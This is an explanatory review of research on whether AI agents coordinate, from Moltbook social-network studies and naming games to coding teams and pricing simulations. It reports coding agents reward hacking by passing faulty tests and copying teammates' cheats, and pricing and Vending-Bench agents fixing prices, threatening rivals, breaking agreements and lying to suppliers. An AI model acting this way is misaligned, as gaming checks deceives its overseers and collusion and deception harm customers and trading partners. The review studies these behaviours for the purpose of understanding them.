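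Such a burst rules out independent agents that each have a steady 5% chance of posting, but it does not show that the agents influenced one another. If the platform edited an instruction file that morning and the edit raised every agent's chance to 30%, about 300 agents would post even if none had read anything by another.

Much weaker links also cause large swings. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the variance of the total is

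N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where N is the number of agents and p is each one's chance of posting. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation in this example rises from 7 to 23, and with ρ = 0.1 it rises to 69. The formula gives the same result whatever causes the correlation, so the size of a burst cannot reveal its origin.

Four mechanisms can make agents act alike without a plan:

- **Shared training:** the agents run on the same language model and have the same leanings.
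- **Shared instructions:** the same text is in all their prompts.
- **Imitation:** an agent copies what it has seen another agent do.
- **Response to rewards:** agents do more of whatever earns votes, tokens or a passing grade.

Agents with the same training or instructions would act alike even if they could not see one another's posts, but imitation would stop. Upvotes would also stop rewarding similar behavior, because they come from other agents, but the tokens for minting could still reward it, because they came from a program outside Moltbook.

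### Claude talking to Claude

Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* reports that the AI company Anthropic connected two instances of its Claude Opus 4 model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the two soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely before drifting into spiritual or poetic language. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same path.

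The two instances in a conversation influence each other, but they have no contact with other pairs. If hundreds of pairs end up on the same subject, the cause must be something they share, such as the model or the opening prompt. Agents on Moltbook that run on the same Claude model could likewise all write about consciousness in the same week without reading one another's posts.

Agents may come to act alike without interacting. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes experiments that each involved only one model. Prompts that kept the model focused on its own processing reliably led GPT, Claude and Gemini models to claim that they had experiences.

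Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to an image model repeatedly copying its own output until a slight bias in each copy grows into a caricature. A small tendency could plausibly build up in conversation the same way. If each turn has a 10% chance of bringing up consciousness, and neither side ever drops the subject, 96% of conversations will have reached it after 30 turns (1 − 0.9³⁰).

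The topic these conversations reach depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%). Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed performativity, and Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself. The 35% for Opus 4 is far below the earlier 90–100%, probably because the summary counts only each conversation's main topic, while the earlier figure includes every conversation that touched on consciousness.

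Newer models from other companies drift too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model sorted self-conversations into six phases, the last two being spiritual or reduced to symbols. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached those phases before the halfway point and stayed in them. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Each model's dialogues also tended to end in their own region, with some overlap between models.

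If agents have similar instructions, but a theme is common among those running on one model and rare among those running on another, the theme probably comes from the model's training. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison on Moltbook because accounts do not show which model they use.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Researchers who run their own agents know the model and the instructions. Wilson, Dang and colleagues put 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and woke each about 400 times (*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, 2026). The control agent used OpenClaw's default settings and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other 12 differed from it in the language model, the personality file (SOUL.md), or the file of rules about autonomy and memory (AGENTS.md).

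| What varied | Agents | Words per post or comment | Submolts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the control) | 1 | 92 | 8 |
| Personality file | 4 | 9 to 261 | 4 to 9 |
| Language model | 4 | 96 to 216 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules and memory | 4 | 66 to 93 | 4 to 11 |

The personality file had the largest effect on length, and the agents largely followed it. Oracle, which was supposed to speak rarely and with certainty, averaged 9 words, while Explainer averaged 261. Contrarian, which was meant to argue, used phrases of disagreement such as "however" and "I disagree" about three times as often as the control.

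Although the researchers varied other instructions, they gave all 13 agents the same seven-step HEARTBEAT.md. At every visit, the agents were to answer comments on their own posts, load the 25 newest posts, pick three that interested them, comment, upvote what they liked, follow agents they had upvoted several times, and perhaps write a post. They woke every 20 minutes. The agents had arranged nothing among themselves. Someone who noticed 13 accounts commenting on new posts at this pace might still have suspected a campaign, and would have been right that one team ran the accounts.

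Nine of the 13 also had OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and encourages the agent to have opinions. Many owners probably never change this file. An agent that reads those sentences at the start of each session can write about what it is becoming without seeing other agents do so. Shared instructions may therefore explain some of the talk about identity on Moltbook, in addition to shared training, but the experiment did not measure how much.

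The study's main weakness is that it had only one agent in each setting. A second control agent might have averaged 70 words or 110, and nobody knows how much agents with the same settings would differ. The gap between 9 and 261 words is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could be. For example, Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it forms no habits. In the pair with cautious rules, Ghost, which had no memory, used 11 submolts, while Sentinel, which had full memory, used 4. But in the pair with more freedom, the agent without memory used 5 and the one with memory used 8.

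The comparison of models has another flaw. The message that woke the control told it to follow its SOUL.md personality, while the message for the four agents on other models told them only to engage with the platform. Some of the difference between those agents and the control may come from the wording.

### One sentence in the instructions

An ordinary instruction can also lead agents to use one another's work. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short sums and a storage space for intermediate results. Each agent's prompt described the space as part of its own workspace, but all four agents shared it, and the prompts didn't mention other agents.

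Two of the agents had halves of the same problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, but neither had the other's number. The run went like this:

1. All four agents looked in the storage space and found it empty.
2. Each saved its own result. The two partners used the names from their tasks, C_B for 34 and C_A for 39.
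3. The partners looked again and saw an entry with the name of the value they lacked.
4. Each read the other's entry, multiplied the numbers and submitted 1,326, the correct answer.

Agents looked a second time because the prompt told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6-astra read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 runs with that clause and in 1 of 50 without it. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got the same two results. When each agent had a private space instead, both partners answered correctly in none of the runs, down from 49 of 50 in one version and 47 in the other.

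These partners coordinated in that each one's answer depended on what the other had done, but neither proposed anything or had been told that the other existed. Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish using another agent's output from intending to communicate. Some agents read another's output by accident. In the same run, the other two agents both saved a result as "eighth_term". One opened the entry, found the other's 77, rejected it as wrong and submitted its own 52.

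Training also mattered. With the clause in place, agents on gpt-5.4 read another agent's entry in all 50 runs, those on Claude Sonnet 5 in 2, and those on Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. The difference came mainly from whether agents saved their intermediate results at all, because agents that saw another agent's entry usually read it, whichever model they ran on.

### The naming game

In the storage experiment, the partners' tasks fitted together from the start. The naming game shows how a whole population can settle on the same habit when no choice is better than any other, much as people in a country come to drive on the same side of the road.

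Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents on the same language model. Each round works as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each chooses a "name", which is a single letter from a list of ten, without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list every time.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
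4. Each agent's prompt keeps a record of its last five rounds, with both players' letters and the points.
5. The program picks another two agents, and the game continues.

The agents have no information that they belong to a group, and their only incentive is to match their current partner. At first, matches are rare, and several letters are about equally popular. Then one letter becomes more popular than the rest, because agents that match on a letter keep using it, which makes further matches on it more likely. With three of the four models, the whole group used the same letter by about population round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

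This was coordination, because each agent adjusted to what its partners had done. It was emergent, because the experimenters didn't choose the letter or specify it in the prompt. No agent ever suggested a letter to the group, so there was no plan.

### A bias that no single agent has

Some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no clear preference on their first move. Ashery and colleagues traced the reason using a simpler game with only the letters Q and M, played by agents running on Llama 3.1.

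On its first move, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically no different from a coin toss. On its second move, it nearly always repeated its first letter if that had matched and switched if it had not. Across all possible histories, it chose M 48.7% of the time, so it still had no overall preference for either letter.

The bias appeared on the third move. Agents that had failed twice, first by playing M against Q and then by playing Q against M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. Agents with the opposite history, Q and then M, went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. An agent with no preference between the letters would return to its first choice equally often in both cases. Over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was now 56.3%. This lead is small, but each extra M makes the next agent more likely to match on M and keep using it.

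Testing the model on its own would have missed this preference, because it depends on memories that an agent acquires only by playing with others. Any attempt to predict the habits that form on a platform from one agent's behavior would have the same problem.

### How many agents can change a convention?

The researchers next took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added a "committed minority" of agents that always played the other letter. The minority's size matters because an agent that keeps meeting others who play the new letter loses points by staying with the old one.

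The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. The Llama 3 groups had 48 members, so 2% is one agent. With Llama 3.1, groups that started on the weaker letter moved to the stronger one without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

A persistent account might therefore change a habit that agents give up easily, but the same effort would fail against a stronger one. These thresholds do not carry over directly to Moltbook. The game rewarded agents for matching, every agent in a group used the same model, and each agent's prompt included its recent rounds. Moltbook offers no such reward for using the same words as everyone else, and many of its agents may remember nothing from their last visit.

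Moltbook's communities have recurring kinds of posts. Feng and colleagues sorted the posts of 189 submolts into clusters by meaning and had a language model judge whether each cluster followed a clear norm. They found at least one such cluster in 130 submolts (69%). Some of these were token-minting posts, whose format came from the protocol's documentation. Others may reflect the submolt's subject, since posts in a community for introductions will look alike even if no agent copies another. These patterns are conventions in the sense of the naming game only if agents would change their wording if the others changed theirs.

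### How cheating spread among coding agents

An experiment can isolate imitation by changing only what agents see of one another's work. Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, and fixed the design and predictions for each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

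The agents had to solve programming problems. Each problem came with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so a correct solution always failed that test. The instructions forbade using any trick to get past a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it used a trick to pass the faulty test.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, its agents cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to imitate. This early cheating was caused by a sentence in the shared team instructions, rather than by teamwork itself. The sentence explained that work passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and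 no such sentence.

Agents then imitated their teammates. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These records came from live teams, so a problem that invited cheating could have led both the teammate and its apparent imitators to cheat. In later experiments, Vaid removed this doubt by planting records and changing one feature at a time.

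| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Agents running one model, Claude Opus 5.5, could see a cheat that had been accepted, but they obeyed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The training that agents share can therefore determine whether they imitate others.

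### Permission or method?

A teammate's cheat could influence an agent by showing that the system tolerates cheating and by providing working code. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed its label. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted, and 68% cheated when the record also included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Approval clearly matters, but so does the example itself. Even when an AI reviewer had examined the cheats and rejected nearly all of them, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

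Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. When an unlabeled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The effect carried over to new problems but hardly outlasted the conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates of cheating were 39% and 32%. Similarly, agents on Moltbook seem to respond to the current thread but change little in their later posts.

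### Networks of 256

The largest experiment arranged agents in 12 networks of 256. Each agent saw six neighbors' unlabeled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code.

On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All the agents had the same model and rule, so training and instructions alone cannot explain that gap. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

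On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The same kind of network can therefore spread a behavior widely or not at all, depending on the task. Honest failures also had an effect. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail the faulty test without cheating.

No agent needed another to cheat, and none proposed that they all cheat. They influenced one another without a joint plan. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of imitation but no evidence of collusion, in which participants gain by acting together.

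Random assignment makes the result convincing, and real incidents lack it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board, and points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those agents may have taken up the exploits because they were already inclined to cheat, so the incident is not evidence of how strongly the board would have affected an ordinary agent.

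### What happens after a popular post?

Upvotes could also make agents act more alike, if agents learned to write what others approve of. Feng and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing what each agent wrote before and after its most upvoted post.

For posting, the researchers calculated the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. A share above 50% means the agent posted more after that success than before it. Among about 45,000 agents ranked by karma, the share averaged about 60% for those with the most karma and fell to about 35% toward the middle. The researchers conclude that rewards lead agents to post more, especially popular ones.

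Much of this pattern follows from how the measure is calculated. Suppose votes have no effect and an agent's most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of its n posts. The expected share of posts after it is (n − 1) ÷ 2n, which is less than half because the popular post counts toward the total but not toward the posts that follow.

| Posts by the agent | Expected share after the most upvoted one |
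|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 20 | 47.5% |

An average of 35% is about what agents with three or four posts would produce if they ignored votes. The 60% among high-karma agents is higher than this calculation allows, but votes may not be the reason. An agent that stays active for weeks earns more karma because it posts more. If its best-received post came in the first days, when the crowd was largest, most of its posts will come after it.

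### Drifting away from the persona

For the second comparison, of subject matter, Feng and colleagues measured how similar each agent's posts were to its profile description, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Among the 9,214 agents with enough posts, average similarity fell from 0.345 before the most upvoted post to 0.256 after it. Similarity fell for 71% of these agents.

A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence here because other things changed at the same time. The same study found that agents moved away from their descriptions anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between their descriptions and all their posts and comments to date fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. New agents often begin by introducing themselves, and an introduction resembles the profile. The token flood of 9 February was another change. An agent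 that started minting after a popular post would seem to have abandoned its persona, even if its owner had installed the minting skill for unrelated reasons.

A control group would help to separate these causes. Researchers could match each agent that had a popular post with another of the same age and activity whose posts had drawn few votes, then compare how the two changed over the same days. Only the extra change in the popular agent could be due to its success. A better test would be to upvote posts at random, so that popularity did not depend on who wrote a post or what it was about.

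The earlier test in which Li and colleagues shuffled the votes came closer to this ideal, and they found no sign that agents' posts moved toward what had earned approval. Upvotes have therefore not been shown to make Moltbook's agents more alike. The evidence is clearer that rewards matter when they are part of the task, as a passing grade was for the coding agents.

### A test that common causes should fail

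All four mechanisms can lead agents to do the same thing. In a group with a division of labor, members instead do different things that fit together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses this difference to test whether a group is more than a collection of similar agents.

The test measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Suppose a staircase lamp has two switches, one on each floor, and is on when exactly one of them is up. If each switch is independently up half the time, seeing only one doesn't help you guess whether the lamp is on, but you can work it out from both. This information is synergistic, meaning it exists only in the combination of the switches.

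Suppose two agents follow the same instruction file, which tells both to post on some days and stay silent on others. The two agents provide redundant information, because watching either one reveals what the file says and watching the other adds nothing.

| Case | From A alone | From B alone | From both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents follow the same file | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
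| Only A follows the file | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to A |
| Staircase lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

In general, the information from both sources is the sum of the redundant part, the part unique to A, the part unique to B and the synergistic part.

A lamp with two switches does not show that the people using them influence each other, since they could be flipping the switches at random. Riedl therefore looks at how a group develops over time. One of the tests asks how well the state of the whole group predicts its own next state, and subtracts what each member predicts alone:

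score = I(group now; group next) − the sum of I(member now; group next)

Here I stands for the information that one thing gives about another. If two agents copy the same signal and it doesn't change before the next round, the group's current state gives 1 bit about its next state, and so does each agent alone. The score is 1 − 2 = −1. If the group's state depends on its members as the lamp does on its switches, and the state also persists, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. Habits can also produce a positive score, since an agent that repeats itself makes the future easier to predict, so the study compares each group with shuffled versions of its data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess, and the other shifts agents' guesses in time so that they no longer line up.

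### Ten agents guess a number

The agents in the study played a game in which their guesses had to add up to a hidden number. They could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and they did not know how many players there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent reacts the same way, the total jumps back and forth past the target. The group does better if some agents change their guesses a lot while others keep theirs the same.

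Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents on GPT-4.1. In a third of the groups, the prompts contained only the rules. In another third, they also gave each agent a persona, and in the last third, they added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Taken together, the groups in all three conditions showed synergy. But the combined behavior of three agents reliably predicted the group's later error only with the added instruction. That instruction also produced the clearest differences in roles, but the success rate was about the same in all conditions.

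The evidence for any one group is weak. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the main shuffle test at the usual 5% level, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance if there were no synergy. The positive result comes from pooling hundreds of groups and from a second analysis that corrects for bias. Such pooling would be much harder on a platform like Moltbook, which has only one history.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose a general rule, based on this work, to guard against mistaking a common cause for teamwork. They would call a system's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Cloned or perfectly synchronized agents fail this standard because they can supply only redundant information.

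The rule would also exclude some real coordination. Once every agent in the naming game says M, you can predict what all the others will say from any one of them, so the information is redundant, even though the agents reached that agreement by adjusting to one another. The rule therefore suits a division of labor better than a convention. A full decomposition also becomes unmanageable with six or more agents, so researchers have to use pairs, triplets or summary scores instead.

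### Shuffling the names

A simpler approach is to shuffle the agents' names in a log and check whether the real data look unusual compared with the shuffled versions. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) used this method on the public wiki where AI agents passed one another answers to a timed test, to check whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours more often than chance would predict.

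A programming mistake made the first attempt seem to find strong evidence of coordination, with a p-value of about 0.0005. The program had kept only pairs of edits by different agents before it shuffled the names, so all 2,286,667 pairs in the real data counted as hits and no shuffled version could score higher. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of hits equaled the number of pairs.

In the corrected test, 88.55% of 27,162 pairs involved different agents, significantly less than in the shuffled data. The share was lower because agents mainly made several edits in a row to the same page, and these long sessions outweighed the exchanges between agents. The agents on this wiki still helped one another, and 31.6% of all edits contained the language they used to pass on answers or ask for news.

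## Do agents collude when it pays?

Sellers who want to keep prices high depend on one another, unlike accounts that mint tokens. They all earn more if every price stays high, but each could earn still more by charging slightly less than the others. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of others, such as customers. Among sellers, it lasts only if they resist undercutting one another.

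### Why high prices can last without a contract

In a simple example, two kiosks on the same street sell the same drinks and set new prices every week. Each earns $10 a week if they compete (N) and $15 if both keep prices high (C). If one undercuts while the other keeps its price high, the undercutter earns $25 that week (D). No court would enforce an agreement to overcharge, so it lasts only if keeping to it is in each kiosk's interest.

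Undercutting is more profitable in a single week. But if the kiosks meet every week and the undercut kiosk responds by competing permanently, the undercutter gains $10 once and loses $5 in every later week. How much those losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives next week. If δ is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now.

- Colluding for good is worth C + δC + δ²C + … = C ÷ (1 − δ).
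- Undercutting now is worth D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN ÷ (1 − δ).

Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

For the kiosks this is (25 − 15) ÷ (25 − 10), or two thirds.

| Discount factor | Value of colluding | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $30 | $35 |
| 2/3 | $45 | $45 |
| 0.8 | $75 | $65 |

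The argument holds only if the kiosks don't know which week is the last. If both know it is week 52, neither can later punish the other for undercutting in that week, so both compete then. Since they will compete in week 52 whatever happens, they have no reason to keep the price high in week 51 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. The condition also only makes it possible for collusion to last. Competing every week is just as stable, so the kiosks still have to reach the high price, by talking or by watching each other's prices.

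More sellers make collusion harder. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) models a simple market of human and AI sellers. Sellers have no costs, and the one with the lowest price gets all the customers, who are split evenly if sellers tie. If *n* sellers share a total profit M, each gets M ÷ *n*. A seller who slightly undercuts the others gets nearly all of M, but the competition that follows leaves almost no profit. The condition for collusion becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. A single seller who refuses to join can take every customer by undercutting the rest.

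### Pricing agents that cannot talk

Calvano and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that pricing programs using Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error, can reach high prices without being instructed to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) names two practical barriers to using such programs: they often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model avoids the first barrier because it comes already trained.

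*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) therefore tested language models in the same market. Two firms each had a separate GPT-4 agent set their prices for 300 periods. In every period, an agent received its cost per unit, a price ceiling, both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written the period before. Nobody gave it the demand formula or told it that its rival was a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

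Leaving aside changes of currency unit, firm 1 sold this many units at price p₁ when its rival charged p₂:

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Each unit cost $1. The products differed a little, so a firm that charged more than its rival still kept some customers. Working through the formula gives the stakes:

| Situation | Price | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
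| Both compete | $1.47 | 22.3 each |
| Both charge what a single owner of the two firms would | $1.92 | 33.7 each |
| One undercuts in the best way, the other stays at $1.92 | $1.66 | 41.2 for the undercutter |

Collusion at the highest joint profit therefore needs a discount factor of only about 0.4.

Every agent's top priority was to maximize the user's long-run profit. One version of the prompt repeated this goal and included an instruction not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and included a note that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times and averaged the results over the last 50 periods.

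Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, though an owner could easily write either one and think it harmless. The first led to clearly higher prices than the second, with total profits close to those of a monopoly. Agents given the first prompt also agreed, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so ignorance does not explain the difference.

In some runs with the first prompt, prices ended above the monopoly level, where both firms earn less than they could. A well-run cartel would avoid such prices, which suggests that at least part of the result came from agents being reluctant to cut prices rather than working out the best joint price.

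### Were the agents afraid of a price war?

Both agents had the same model and the same prompt, so they could have set high prices without responding to each other. Fish and colleagues therefore checked the agents' written plans and price movements for signs that each was responding to the other.

The plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the first prompt wrote about 60% of the sentences on avoiding a price war, although they wrote slightly fewer sentences overall.

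To find out whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers used a technique they call implantation. They rewound a finished run to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. They did this with each of three sentences, for both agents in all 42 runs and for each of periods 2 to 13, for a total of 3,024 restarts. The agents set substantially higher prices than they had without the implant. The worry can raise prices, but it appeared in fewer than three sentences per thousand, so it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

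The price records fit the theory too. When one agent cut its price, the other on average cut its own and then raised it again over several periods. An agent that simply kept its price near its rival's would leave a similar record, even if the cut wasn't meant as punishment. The difference hardly matters to customers, since either response makes undercutting less attractive.

### What newer pricing experiments add

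In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their findings with GPT-4, now an old model, also hold with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The findings also hold when demand is noisy or unequal, when the firms use different kinds of pricing algorithm, and when the prompt tells agents to discount future profits. The result with different algorithms is the most useful evidence against a common cause, because one model's tendency to set high prices cannot explain what another program does.

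*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tests the effect of the discount factor directly. Two agents told to use a factor of 0.95 settled about 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. In the market Fish and colleagues used, which has the same competitive price, that would be roughly 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. One agent explained that its price of $1.79 was just below its opponent's and would avoid a price war. Two agents with a factor of 0, which counts only the current period, settled at the competitive price in ten runs.

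As the repeated-game condition predicts, these agents colluded at a discount factor of 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.4, but not at 0. An owner can therefore change the outcome by changing one number in the prompt, but few owners would choose 0 because it tells the agent to ignore the firm's future.

In all these experiments, the collusion is visible only in prices. No agent proposed anything to another, so a regulator reading the agents' messages would find no first step toward collusion.

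### Vending machines with email

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, built *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent finds wholesalers, bargains by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its spot. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can talk, trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score.

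The benchmark's published prompt makes profit the agent's primary goal and adds that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Nobody told the agents to form a cartel, but several did, and their proposals are on record because they had to use email.

The first widely reported case came in February 2026. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, then wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 agreed to a joint price, raised its main drinks by about 34%, and noted a few steps later that the others had kept to the deal. It also threatened a seller who had strayed, writing that in a price war "Eastport would bleed out first". This is the same punishment as in the kiosk example, where sellers compete hard against anyone who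 cuts prices.

These cases go further than any joint plan documented on Moltbook. An agent made a proposal, others accepted it, and at least one then changed its prices, possibly at a cost to itself.

| 2026 report | Competitors | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 proposed, and the other three agreed |
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed; Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
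| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Sol proposed a minimum price, the others agreed, and Sol undercut them |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

The June results come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and rest on five games. To get more data, the company ran 24 rounds of other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 rounds, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain. Part of the gap may be due to Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents. But the share of its emails that discussed coordination was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

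### A floor of $2.15

In the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price-fixing agreement and then broke it, according to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026). All three sellers were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, states that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but promised not to report it to the simulated head office. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to that office and demanded a fine or disqualification. The office gave every complaint the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

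A one-cent price cut can pay, as an example with invented sales figures shows. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and choose the cheapest machine, as Andon Labs says they nearly always do in the Arena. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles at a margin of 65 cents and earns $19.50 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and the others don't, it sells all 90 at a margin of 64 cents and earns $57.60, which is $38.10 more.

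How long the gain from cheating lasts depends on how the rivals respond. If they match the $2.14 price, all three earn $19.20 a day, and the cheat loses only 30 cents a day compared with the old agreement, so the gain would take 127 days to use up. If the rivals drop to their cost of $1.50 and stay there, the gain is gone in two days, though the rivals also earn nothing. Opus 5 matched the price, which is a weak punishment. These figures are for a machine that can hold enough bottles for everyone, and a machine that runs out gains less from cheating.

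Opus 5 also broke agreements, 11 in all, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized the TechCrunch report. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which both rivals undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also began selling stock wholesale and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This binds competitors more strongly than a promise, because one that charges different prices can lose its supply.

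Proposing cartels did not reliably pay either. Fable 5, the only model to start one in the June games, finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider such as GPT-5.5 can sell to the customers a cartel's prices drive away. But Fable 5 may have lost for other reasons, since it also did worse than Opus 4.7 when playing alone. Andon Labs lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in the single-player test, so that figure is not evidence of what collusion earned, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents it as a record balance resulting from competition between agents.

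### Same goal, different models

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in four games and turned it down every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either.

The change of opponents cannot fully explain this, because Opus 5.5 considered colluding and decided against it. The most likely cause is a difference in training. But collusion has not declined steadily with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude on ethical grounds, Opus 4.6 then organized a cartel, Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than the models just before it, and Opus 5 colluded in every game. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 joined a cartel, GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one, and GPT-6 Sol stayed out. An owner who upgrades an agent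 to the next version therefore cannot assume that it will collude, or refuse to, as the old one did.

The September models refused to fix prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, reduced the prices it had paid by about 20% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

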